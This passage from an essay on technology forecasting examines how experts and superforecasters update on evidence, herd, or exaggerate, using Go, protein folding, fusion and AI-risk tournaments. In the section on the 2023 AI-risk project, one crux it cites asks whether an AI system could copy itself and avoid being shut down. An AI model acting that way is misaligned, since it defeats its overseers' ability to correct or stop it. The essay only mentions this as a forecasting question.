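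Neither Coulom nor AlQuraishi could have known exactly when that would happen. Forecasters in Go and protein prediction implicitly assumed that their fields would carry on much as before, but then both fields received resources that few people had counted on. The American fusion planners of 1976 were in the opposite position, because they had based their dates on funding that never came.

But money alone doesn't explain AlphaFold's results. Its first team had only about ten researchers, while the academic field had perhaps a few hundred. AlQuraishi credits the people first, then how DeepMind organised them. Its experienced staff worked full time towards a single goal, whereas university groups had constant turnover and researchers who needed to make their own names. DeepMind also had a great deal of computing power by academic standards. Training AlphaFold 2 used about 128 of Google's specialised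 AI chips for several weeks.

The new methods mattered most where specialists had misjudged the obstacle. Nobody could write down rules for judging Go positions, so programmers had found a way to avoid judging them, but AlphaGo learned to do it from examples. Protein specialists thought the remaining gains in accuracy would require physics, but AlphaFold 2 achieved most of them by learning from known structures. Experts in both fields had good evidence that progress would be slow with their own methods, but weaker evidence that it would be slow with every method.

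### Why famous surprises are a poor sample

People remember Hut's hundred-year forecast and the laughter in 2012 because AlphaGo won. If no program had beaten the best Go players until 2040, the laughter would have seemed like good judgement, and writers would be quoting Hsu as another overconfident engineer. Hsu's own article opens with a forecast that was too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that a computer would surpass humans at chess within ten years, but it took forty.

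Suppose specialists give each of a hundred hard problems a 5% chance of being solved in the next four years. If they are calibrated, about five will be solved. Journalists will write about those five and pay little attention to the other ninety-five, and for each success they will be able to quote an expert who thought it very unlikely.

Grace gave a similar warning in 2013 about measuring progress in algorithms. The areas people report on may be the ones that improved unusually fast, so she preferred competitions, and problems that someone had singled out before the progress happened. CASP and computer Go meet that standard as records of progress, because both had years of recorded results before DeepMind entered. But they are a poor sample of expert forecasts, because we chose them after we knew the outcomes.

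## Do experts misjudge the strength of evidence?

In a laboratory, an experimenter can fix the strength of the evidence in advance and calculate exactly how far a forecast should move. This avoids a problem with famous cases like AlphaGo, which people choose after they know the result. In sixty years of such experiments, volunteers have underreacted to strong evidence and overreacted to weak evidence. Experts who forecast real events show some of the same habits, though nobody can measure theirs as precisely.

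### Chips from a bag

The psychologist Ward Edwards described the classic experiment in *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968). One bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue ones, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter tosses a coin to choose a bag, and a volunteer draws chips from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. After twelve draws produce eight red chips and four blue, the volunteer estimates how likely it is that they came from the mostly red bag.

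People typically say 70% to 80%. The correct answer follows from Bayes' rule. A red chip is 7/3 times as probable from the mostly red bag as from the other, so each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by the same amount. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, which leaves four:

odds = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 29.6, or a probability of about 97%

One red chip would justify an answer of 70%, and two would justify 84%. The volunteers have seen a surplus of four red chips but answer as if it were one or two. Edwards used the term *conservatism* for this tendency to revise in the right direction but not far enough. He wrote that, as a rough rule, people need two to five observations to revise as much as one observation justifies.

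Edwards thought that people understood what each chip meant but were bad at combining several of them. In *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, Phillips and Edwards (1966) found that conservatism shrank when each item of evidence was less informative.

In 2019, the economist Daniel Benjamin reviewed 21 papers with 500 experimental conditions of this kind and concluded that underreaction was by far the more common error. But in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) noticed that when earlier experimenters showed people a single item of evidence, they had never used bags more evenly mixed than 60/40, so nobody had tested how people respond to very weak evidence.

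### Anchoring is a different mistake

*Anchoring* means staying too close to a number one started from or was shown. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made it famous in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at 10 or 65, spun it, and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number. Then they asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

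In another of their experiments, students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by far too little. Anyone who extrapolates rapid growth from its first few steps risks the same error.

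Anchoring has replicated unusually well. Klein and colleagues put four anchoring questions to more than 6,000 people in 36 groups and found larger effects than the original researchers had (*Investigating Variation in Replicability*, 2014).

Anchoring is being pulled toward a starting number, and conservatism is giving evidence too little weight. Writers often confuse them because both can leave a forecast too close to where it began. The volunteers with the chips showed conservatism. They started from 50%, which was correct because a coin toss had chosen the bag, but their estimates still ended up too low. The people who watched the wheel had learned nothing about Africa, so their whole error came from the starting number.

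Suppose a listener adopts 2060 as the date for commercial fusion only because a conference speaker mentioned it. That listener is anchored, even if they weigh every later result correctly. Someone is conservative if they have good reasons for 2060 but then give each new result half the weight it deserves. An outsider who sees only the published dates can't tell these two people apart, but an experimenter could by giving people random starting numbers and the same evidence. Anchored people's answers would still vary with the starting number, while conservative people would move less than they should in response to stronger evidence.

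### When people overreact

By the 1970s psychologists also had plenty of evidence that people leap to conclusions. In *Decision Under Conflict*, Tversky (1990) summarises how he and a former student, Dale Griffin, reconciled this with conservatism. They distinguished the *strength* of evidence (how extreme it looks), which people mainly respond to, from its *weight* (how reliable it is or how much of it there is).

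A coin might be biased to land heads either 70% or 30% of the time. One person sees 4 heads in 5 tosses and another sees 32 heads in 60. As with the chips, only the surplus of heads over tails matters. The surplus of three in 5 tosses justifies a 93% probability that the coin favors heads, and the surplus of four in 60 tosses justifies 97%. Yet people find 4 heads in 5 tosses more convincing.

Edwards mostly showed people large samples that were only moderately extreme, and they underreacted. Tversky and Kahneman asked researchers whether striking results from small samples would replicate, and the researchers were too confident that they would. Neglect of the evidence's weight, in this case the sample size, could explain both findings. In another experiment, Tversky and Griffin asked people to predict how they and someone they had just met would behave in a series of simple games. Participants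 were overconfident about the stranger, of whom they had only a vivid first impression, and slightly underconfident about themselves.

Augenblick and colleagues then filled the gap at the weak end. They told 500 people about two decks of cards, one with more diamonds and the other with more spades, showed them one card from a randomly chosen deck, and asked which deck it came from. The decks ranged from almost evenly mixed to about 95/5. If S is the natural logarithm of the card's likelihood ratio, people behaved on average as if it were:

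perceived S = 0.88 × S^0.76

With a 90/10 deck, the likelihood ratio is 9 and its natural log, S, is 2.2. People treated S as about 1.6, so they said roughly 83% instead of 90%. With a 51/49 deck, they said nearly 52% instead of 51%. The second error is tiny in percentage points, but it means they treated the card as almost twice as informative as it was. People switched from overreacting to underreacting at around 64/36.

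The economists argue that people usually know which way to revise their beliefs after news but have only a rough idea how far, so they treat weak news as stronger than it is and strong news as weaker. Consistent with this explanation, the pattern was stronger among people who had less practice at the task or did worse on a test of careful reasoning.

The pattern also appeared outside the card game. Five hundred basketball fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter of a hypothetical game, when one basket means little, and underreacted to those in the fourth. The economists also compared how much beliefs moved with how much uncertainty fell, using more than five million trades on a sports betting market and about 20 years of prices for stock-market options. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off, which is the setting closest to a forecast of a distant technology. In the last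 two weeks, options prices moved by about the right amount or too little.

Whether people update too little or too much also depends on the question they are asked. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) gave people the same information and asked two kinds of question. People underreacted when judging the hidden state that had produced the information, but overreacted when forecasting the next outcome. A fusion specialist might likewise be too slow to decide that a reactor design works and too quick to raise a forecast of its next test result.

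### Noticing that a trend has changed

Technology forecasters often have to judge whether an old pattern still holds. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) opens with two companies that judged wrongly. In the late 1980s, Xerox saw Japanese chipmakers moving to an X-ray manufacturing method and shifted substantial resources to follow them, but the industry never made the change. In the late 1970s, the bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed mountain bikes as a fad and lost its lead in the American market as a result.

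In a controlled experiment, 40 people watched coloured balls drawn one at a time from a mostly red bin. Before each draw, the computer might switch permanently to a mostly blue bin. The chance of a switch ranged from 2% to 20% per draw, and the colour split in the bins ranged from 60/40 to 90/10. The participants knew these numbers. After each of ten balls, they stated the probability that the switch had happened.

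Participants paid too much attention to the balls and too little to the bins and the chance of a switch, which Massey and Wu call *system neglect*. In the 60/40 condition, a ball's likelihood ratio was 1.5, but participants answered as if it were about 2.1. In the 90/10 condition, the ratio was 9, and they answered as if it were about 5.5. They also adjusted too little for how often the system changed. In this first experiment, they mostly underreacted to signs of change. The theory predicts where underreaction will be worse, but not which error will be more common overall.

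A second experiment addressed the objection that careless answers might produce the same pattern. The researchers chose sequences of balls so that the correct final answer was always close to 40%, 50% or 60%, whichever bins were used and however likely a switch was. People's estimates were still too high when signals were noisy and change was rare, and too low when signals were clear and change was common.

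In the third experiment, fifty people predicted the colour of the next ball for nine cents per correct answer. They should have switched to blue once the balls were more likely than not to be coming from the blue bin. On average, they waited until that probability was 90% when signals were clearest and change was most common, but switched at 11% when signals were noisiest and change was rarest. A later brain-imaging study of 30 people, *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, found the same pattern.

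### What this predicts for technology

Suppose forecasters in two fields each see one good result. The numbers come from the two ends of the ball experiment:

| | Chance that the trend changes this year | Likelihood ratio of the good result | Correct chance that it has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady field, staged demonstration | 2% | 1.5 | 3% |
| Fast-changing field, independent test | 20% | 9 | 69% |

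Someone who judges only by how good the result looks might say 30% in both cases, which is ten times what the demonstration warrants but less than half of what the test warrants.

So we would expect forecasters to overreact to demonstrations and underreact to real changes of trend. A demonstration is like four heads in five coin tosses, a striking result from very little data. Google's accident-free test miles in 2012, for example, sounded impressive but revealed very little about fatal crashes. A change of trend is more often like 32 heads in 60 tosses, because it can consist of many slightly better results, none of them newsworthy.

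The history of Go partly fits this pattern. In 2014, specialists gave two flat years more weight than three decades of progress, reacting strongly to weak evidence that a steady system had changed. But Metaculus forecasters changed their forecasts a lot when DeepMind announced its first win over a professional, so people don't always underreact to strong evidence. That win was easier to interpret than a long run of modest benchmark improvements, which forecasters have to combine, and Edwards thought people were worst at combining evidence.

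### Experts who turned out to be wrong

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock described his research on people who, unlike students drawing chips, have reputations at stake. He asked specialists in politics and economics how confident they were in their own view of a situation, and how likely various outcomes would be if that view was right and if a rival view was right. Their answers about the outcomes fixed the likelihood ratio in advance. Once the outcome was known, he asked again how confident they were in their view.

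Suppose an expert is 70% confident in a theory. She says an event has an 80% chance of happening within five years if the theory is right, and a 40% chance if the rival theory is right. Five years pass and the event doesn't happen. The likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.6, or one third, which cuts her odds from 7/3 to 7/9, so her confidence should fall to 44%. If she now says 65%, she is contradicting her own earlier answers, and a critic can point this out without having an opinion about the theory.

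Tetlock found that experts whose predictions had failed updated their beliefs much less than their own earlier answers implied they should. They justified this by saying that the event had almost happened, that something outside the theory had interfered, or that they were right about the direction and wrong only about the timing.

When a predicted technology hasn't arrived, forecasters most often say that it is merely late. This can be a good excuse, depending on the original forecast. A forecaster whose bell curve centred on year 30 could fairly use it at year 35, but would need a better explanation by year 50.

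This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether experts misjudge the strength of evidence, since the experts themselves stated how strong the evidence would be. One weakness is that an expert who hears of a failed prediction may honestly realise that the likelihoods they gave earlier were careless. Changing them afterwards is reasonable if the expert would also have changed them after a success, but suspicious otherwise.

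### Why good forecasters take small steps

Tetlock later helped run a four-year forecasting tournament on world events. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 of its forecasters, who answered 481 questions between them. The average forecaster made two forecasts per question and changed their forecast by 20 percentage points at a time. Those the organisers had already identified as superforecasters made about five forecasts per question and changed them by 11 points at a time.

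The researchers sorted the 515 by how often and how far they moved, then scored them on different questions. The measure was the Brier score, a squared error in which 0 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 0.5:

| Usual updates | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.29 |
| Large and frequent | 0.37 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.39 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.43 |

Forecasters who made small updates had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Their results are therefore not a reason for others to deliberately make smaller updates. Frequent updaters started no better than anyone else but improved more as a question went on. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the scores with larger and smaller updates, and found that the typical forecaster underreacted very slightly. Making every update 30% smaller worsened final forecasts by up to 4%, while making updates 20%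 to 30% larger improved them by only 0.3%. About 65% of the forecasters would have done better with larger updates, and 25% with smaller ones.

The movement test showed the opposite, that forecasts in the tournament moved too much on average, as Augenblick and Rabin also found. Only people who made small updates came close to the rational benchmark.

Both results can be true if many first forecasts were careless. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening throughout. A forecaster hastily says 80%, then reconsiders and revises to 30%. She should have gone further, to 20%. But her one revision adds 0.25 to belief movement, while a rational forecaster starting at 80% averages 0.16 over the whole question. She is therefore classed as too volatile even though she moved too little from a bad starting point.

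Improving forecasters' initial estimates worked better. About an hour of training, which included looking up how often similar events had happened before, made forecasters 8% to 10% more accurate. Their updates were also 12% smaller, although nobody had told them to make small ones.

These questions typically lasted about three months and concerned events that often developed gradually. Atanasov and colleagues warn that the results may not apply where large shifts are common, as in drug trials, whose data become public in a few highly informative steps. Much technology news arrives the same way. For example, a forecaster who moved by only 11 points after AlphaGo's first win against a professional would have updated far too little.

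### A slow panel with hasty members

Surveys of technology experts usually publish an average or median forecast, and changes in it can misrepresent how individual experts update. An average can lag because some forecasters miss the news, as in Coibion and Gorodnichenko's model. But missed news alone doesn't explain why the economists in Bordalo and colleagues' surveys overreacted individually while their average forecast underreacted. Both can happen when each forecaster knows something the others don't.

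Suppose a hundred experts expect a reactor to be finished on schedule, give or take ten months (one standard deviation). Each then hears privately from a different engineer on the project. The engineers' guesses are right on average, but each is off by about twenty months in one direction or the other. An expert who has heard one such guess should give it a weight of:

10² / (10² + 20²) = 0.2

Experts overreact when they give a report a weight of 0.3 but it deserves only 0.2. An expert who hears that a reactor will be finished thirty months early then forecasts that it will be nine months early, when six would be right. Over many projects, each expert will find that their revisions are too large and later have to be partly reversed.

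Now suppose the reactor really will be ten months early. The hundred guesses average about ten months, so the panel's average forecast moves by three months. It is still seven months short, and will keep moving in the same direction as the experts hear more. Anyone who could see all hundred guesses would have moved their forecast by 9.6 months immediately, because the engineers' errors largely cancel out. When errors are regressed on revisions, the slope is about −0.33 for individual forecasts, indicating overreaction, and about 2.3 for the average forecast, indicating strong underreaction.

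If the experts all watch the same demonstration, averaging their forecasts no longer hides their mistake. Suppose the demonstration suggests that the reactor will be thirty months early, and is no more reliable than one engineer's guess. Every expert forecasts nine months early, so the panel's average is also nine, when it should be six. A panel of technologists could therefore be slow to reflect what its members know separately and still overreact to what they have all seen. Researchers need each member's forecasts over time to tell the two apart, and a survey that recruits new people for every wave doesn't collect these.

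### How far the findings carry over

The size of these errors probably doesn't carry over to technology. The volunteers knew what was in the bags, but nobody knows how much more likely a prototype is if fusion will succeed by 2040 than if it won't, so caution makes more sense. If the bags were really 55/45, the surplus of four red chips would justify only 69% confidence, close to what Edwards's volunteers said. People who have learned to distrust the numbers they are given may also do so in the laboratory.

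Technology results are also less independent than draws of poker chips from a bag. Eight successes from one laboratory using one method may share a flaw, so an expert who counted them as eight separate pieces of evidence would overreact. An expert who gives them less weight can be right to do so, even if the forecast looks conservative.

The neglect of weight is more likely to carry over, since it appeared among students, basketball fans and traders with money at risk. Feedback did little to correct it. In their first experiment, Massey and Wu told participants after every round whether and when the switch had happened, but most of the improvement came in the first few rounds. People forecasting a new reactor may wait decades for such feedback. Their problem is also more complicated, and *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) presents a model in which complexity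 makes overreaction more likely.

The theory of weak and strong signals assumes that people notice the evidence and agree on which way it points. Specialists may never read a result from a rival field, and so underreact to it regardless of its strength. They may also disagree about its direction. One person may take a billion-dollar investment in fusion as a sign that reactors are near, while another takes it as a sign of how much work is left.

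Economic surveys are a limited guide to technology forecasting because their forecasters predict the same few quantities every quarter and soon learn how they did. Tetlock's method suits technology better because it can show a faulty update from a single event. For example, researchers could ask fusion specialists now how likely SPARC is to reach scientific energy gain in 2027 if commercial plants are feasible by 2040, and if they are not. Once the result is known, researchers could compare the specialists' new forecasts for commercial plants with the forecasts their earlier answers imply.

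## Do colleagues, careers and money distort published forecasts?

The experiments on evidence measured what people believed, but a published forecast is also a public statement, and people have reasons to say things they don't quite believe. An engineer who privately expects a reactor in 2045 might publish 2035 because everyone else in the field says 2035, or because a funder wants to hear it. Another might publish 2028 because an unusual date attracts press coverage.

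Most of the evidence on pressure from colleagues, careers and money comes from studies of people who forecast company profits or national economies. Those results come out every few months, so economists can compare thousands of forecasts with what happened.

### Why forecasts cluster

Experts may publish similar forecasts because they have read the same results. They would then agree even if they had never spoken to each other, and nobody would have made a mistake.

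Experts can also learn from each other's forecasts, and this can go wrong even when everyone reasons well. Suppose each expert has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time, and they take turns predicting whether a reactor will open on time. The first two say yes based on their own evidence. The third expert's evidence points to no, but this cancels only one of the two yeses, so she should still think the reactor is 70% likely to open on time, and she says yes. The fourth expert can't tell what the third one's evidence was, so she is in the same position and also says yes, as does everyone after her.

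*Learning from the behavior of others* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1998) uses such "informational cascades" to explain why people converge on the same behaviour and why crowds are prone to error. If the reactor is going to be late, there is a 9% chance that the first two experts both have misleading evidence. In that case a hundred experts will all be wrong, because the other 98 follow the first two.

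Publishing probabilities would mostly prevent these cascades. The third expert would say 70% if her evidence disagreed with the others' and 93% if it agreed, so the fourth could work out what she had seen. Romano reports in *Informational Cascades in Financial Economics* that cascades are rare in asset markets for a similar reason: prices adjust continuously as traders reveal what they know.

*Herding* means moving a published forecast closer to other people's forecasts than the information in them justifies. The usual explanation is that forecasters are protecting their reputations.

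### Copying to look skilled

Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) showed that managers who care about how employers judge their ability can rationally copy each other's investments and ignore what they privately know. The argument assumes that skilled managers tend to receive the same information, so disagreeing with a colleague looks like a sign of incompetence.

Suppose half of all forecasters are skilled. The skilled ones all read the evidence the same way, and they are right 80% of the time. The unskilled ones are no better than coin tosses. A reactor has a 50% chance of opening on time, and the first forecaster says that it will. The second forecaster's evidence says that it won't. The two readings cancel, so she is back at 50%. If the audience assumes that both forecasters are honest, it will later give these chances that the second one is skilled:

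| Second forecaster's answer | If the reactor is on time | If it is late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "On time", like the first | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| "Late" | 13% | 53% | 33% |

Being wrong along with someone else barely hurts her, because two skilled people would make the same mistake. Being wrong alone hurts her badly, while being right alone helps only a little. She will therefore say "on time". She would say so even if more private news convinced her that the chance was only 20%, because copying would give her an average of 50%, compared with 45% for an honest forecast.

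Ottaviani and Sørensen pointed out in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment* that herding doesn't require skilled people to see the same thing. If each skilled forecaster in the example reads the evidence independently, the second gains nothing by copying the first when the reactor has a 50% chance of being on time. But if everyone thought the chance was 60% before either forecaster spoke, the second does better by saying "on time" whatever her evidence, because that answer is more likely to be right.

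These calculations assume that the audience trusts the forecasters. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, a review by Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), also covers audiences that know about the incentive. Forecasters who expect to be believed shade their forecasts towards what everyone already thought. Once the audience allows for this, shading stops working, and the forecasts become vague instead of biased. Experts who predict that a technology will arrive "in the 2030s" may be vague for the same reason.

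In laboratory experiments, forecasters behave partly as the theory predicts. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, evaluators compared reporters' reports with the outcome to judge how well informed the reporters were. Reporters told the truth more often when the outcome was more uncertain, which matches the difference between 50% and 60% in the reactor example.

### Standing out to get attention

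Some forecasters gain more by disagreeing with the others. *Rational Bias In Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models a market in which regular clients watch a forecaster's whole record, while occasional clients go to whoever did best last time. A forecaster who depends on occasional clients needs to beat the others, so a correct forecast is worth little if everyone else made it too.

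In a simple example, a hundred forecasters all believe that a technology has a 50% chance of arriving in 2035, a 30% chance in 2040 and a 20% chance in 2045. Those who name the correct year split a prize equally. If everyone says 2035, each can expect 0.5% of the prize on average. One person who switches to 2045 can expect 20%, or forty times as much. Others will switch too, until fifty people say 2035, thirty say 2040 and twenty say 2045. Then nobody can gain by switching. The forecasters appear to disagree, but the share of them naming each year matches the probability they all privately give it.

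This would badly mislead anyone studying their updates. Suppose good news raises the chance of 2035 to 60% and lowers the chance of 2045 to 10%. Ten people move their forecasts from 2045 to 2035, and the other ninety keep theirs. An observer would see ten people overreacting and ninety refusing to update, although all one hundred changed their beliefs by the same correct amount.

Laster and colleagues tested the model on twenty years of forecasts of American economic growth from a newsletter that names its contributors. The average forecast was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters regularly differed from it by a wide margin. Those whose pay depended most on publicity differed the most.

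### Which professions herd?

Comparing forecasts with outcomes is a better test for distortion than measuring how far forecasts are from the average. Distance alone can't reveal distortion, because an honest forecaster with unusual information will also be far from the average. When a forecast is above average, the outcome will usually be higher than the forecast if the forecaster shaded it towards the average, and lower if the forecaster exaggerated its difference from the average. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati applied this test to stock analysts' profit forecasts in *Who Herds?* (2006) and found that the analysts exaggerated.

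In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (2000), Hong, Kubik and Solomon found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after a bold forecast, even when it was no less accurate. They also kept their forecasts closer to the average. This is compatible with the evidence of exaggeration, since inexperienced analysts could exaggerate less than experienced ones without herding.

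Lamont found a similar pattern among economists whose forecasts appeared under their names in *Business Week*. As they became older and better established, their forecasts became more extreme and less accurate (*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, 2002). When Stark repeated the analysis in 1997 on a Philadelphia Federal Reserve survey that publishes answers without names, his results contradicted Lamont's. Anonymity is an obvious explanation for the difference, but the two surveys also recruited different people.

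Reputation can also affect how people revise their own forecasts. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, modelled managers who judge evidence correctly but want to seem quick to learn. Early on, they exaggerate their response to new information to show that they have learned something. Later they respond too little, because a large change would suggest that their earlier judgements were poor.

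Nobody has run these tests on people who forecast fusion or AI, because too few of their forecasts can be checked yet. By analogy, a consultant whose income depends on publicity is likely to exaggerate, while a junior member of a committee writing an official roadmap is likely to give a date close to the chairman's.

### What happens when people see each other's answers?

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) tested social influence with no careers at stake. They asked 144 people factual questions and had them estimate each answer five times. Between estimates, some people saw the group's average, some saw everyone's answers, and others saw neither.

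People who saw others' answers moved their estimates closer together and became more confident, but their collective estimate did not become more accurate. The true answer also tended to end up near the edge of the group's range, so an outsider relying on that range would have misjudged where the truth lay.

Some arithmetic shows how this happens. Measured in squared errors:

error of the average = average individual error − spread of the forecasts

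Suppose a technology will take 20 years to arrive, and four experts forecast 12, 16, 26 and 30 years. Their average forecast is 21. The average squared error of the individual forecasts is 54 and their variance is 53. The difference, 1, is the squared error of the average forecast. If each expert moves halfway to the average, the average individual error falls from 7 years to 3.5, but the average forecast is still 21. If they move nine-tenths of the way, all four forecasts lie between 20.1 and 21.9, a range that excludes the true answer. Each expert is then more accurate, but the group's average is no better, and the narrow range makes the group look almost certain.

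The outcome is better if the people who know least move most. If the expert who said 30 moves to 26 and no one else moves, the average becomes exactly 20. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) generalizes this point with a mathematical model that reproduces the earlier experiment's results. In the model, whether influence helps or harms a group depends on how diverse and accurate its members were at the start.

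The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is meant to let experts learn from one another without social pressure. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and sometimes the reasons for them, and then revise their own. In an early trial that Dalkey and Helmer described in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. By the last round, the highest answer was about twice the lowest, though nobody could check whether the experts had converged on the right number.

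Delphi usually improved accuracy where researchers could check it. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, counted twelve studies in which a Delphi group's final answers beat a simple average of individual answers, two in which they did worse and two ties. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, Delphi groups did better in five studies, worse in one and tied in two. Many of these studies used students and questions with known answers, so they are stronger evidence that anonymous revision beats a meeting than that a Delphi panel can predict when a technology will arrive thirty years ahead.

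Anonymity protects forecasters from ridicule, so it would have helped in 2012, when an audience laughed at the one man who thought a machine would master Go within ten years. It doesn't correct errors that experts share because they have all read the same misleading reports.

### Four months of arguing about AI risk

Forecasters who see only each other's numbers have little reason to trust them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament let 89 experts and 80 superforecasters exchange arguments as well as numbers. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. For four months the participants forecast the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons and other threats, explained their reasoning and discussed it in teams. They could win money for persuasive explanations.

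The median specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's forecasts much.

There was more movement within each side. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the spread of superforecasters' estimates for the date of the first advanced AI system shrank by 38% during the tournament. The spread among AI specialists grew by 35%, but only nine of them answered the question. Superforecasters may have learned from each other or merely drifted toward each other's estimates, and we can't tell which from the spread alone.

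Some participants blamed the format in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One recalled that his teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the question. Another said he couldn't remember ever changing his mind in a comment thread. A third commenter gave dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

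*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a second project, in April and May 2023, in which the institute removed most of these obstacles. It recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They held one-on-one video calls with the other side, usually with a moderator, and had to summarise each other's views, which they could do well by the end.

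The forecasts were for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers:

| Group | Median at the start | Median after eight weeks | Individual changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% | Six lower, none higher |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | Five higher, four lower, one corrected typing error |

The gap between the two groups shrank by a fifth in percentage points. But the worried group's odds were still about 208 times the sceptics' at the end, down from 333 times at the start.

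Argument probably explains little of even that change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three cited the fact that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. Only one cited a better understanding of a point under discussion, how often other species had died out after humans arose.

### Stubbornness, or evidence that had not arrived?

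Karger and colleagues favour the explanation that participants in 2022 changed their forecasts so little because they were looking for support for their existing views. People who were carefully weighing evidence should have moved more, they argue. They would expect this bias to be stronger on questions about a future so distant that the answer would come too late to embarrass anyone. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These believers also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

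The overestimates are more convincing evidence because people misread something they could have checked. Forecasts that are extreme only in the long run are harder to interpret, because we would also expect them if two theories of AI implied similar outcomes for the 2020s and very different ones for the 2080s.

The 2023 project was designed to look for this. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", events that would mostly be settled by 2030 and might change someone's forecast for 2100. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find by then that an AI system could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that knowing the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to about 21.5 on average. We should not expect eight weeks of conversation to close much of the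 gap if seven years of events would close only about a twentieth of it.

The two groups also disagreed less about the distant future than about 2100. The worried group gave a median 40% chance that AI would cause extinction or some other severe harm within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. The worried group expected AI to replace humans by 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. Much of the disagreement was therefore about speed. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what had happened to large mammals when humans appeared.

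Reasonable people can continue to disagree because they started with different beliefs. Robert Aumann proved that rational people must agree if they share the same prior and know each other's current probabilities. But as *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out, real people seldom share a prior, and they can't be sure that others are stating their probabilities honestly. The theorem therefore doesn't show that either group is irrational.

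Scientists who collaborate with their critics don't often change each other's minds. In a survey described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

The evidence from 2023 fits disagreement about future events better than stubbornness. The worried participants changed their forecasts in response to real events, and both groups could state the other's case. Still, people can sincerely disagree about starting assumptions even when one side's are unreasonable. The accuracy of their short-term forecasts hasn't settled the matter. On 38 of the 2022 tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025, experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential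 Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

In 2030, researchers will be able to run a stricter test by checking whether the participants change their forecasts for 2100 by as much as they said in advance that each crux would change them.

However, for both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would become more or less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably sensible, because trusted peers who change their minds have usually learned something. But if everybody waits for their peers to change their minds first, a whole group can respond late to evidence that each member has already seen.

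### Founders, specialists and professional sceptics

A company founder has a more direct reason to publish an early date, because investors may not fund a company that gives a late one. In 2025, fusion companies were more optimistic about their own plants than about the industry as a whole, which may reflect the need to attract investors.

A founder can have good reason to announce an earlier date than they expect to meet. Suppose a founder's real forecast for a technology's arrival is a bell curve centred on year 30, with a standard deviation of 10 years. If announcing a date that is too late costs the company three times as much per year of error as announcing one that is too early, the best choice is year 23, which has a 25% chance of being met. If the technology hasn't arrived by year 30, the same rule gives year 33. The announced date has then slipped by ten years, but the founder's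 median forecast has slipped by only seven. Founders who follow this rule will miss three in four of the dates they announce, even if they update perfectly.

Economists' standard tests would classify this founder as irrational. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, showed that these tests can hardly distinguish a forecaster who reasons badly from one who would rather err in one direction than the other. The regressions of forecast errors on revisions have the same weakness. A forecaster who appears to overreact might be exaggerating for publicity, and one who appears to underreact might be standing by an earlier statement.

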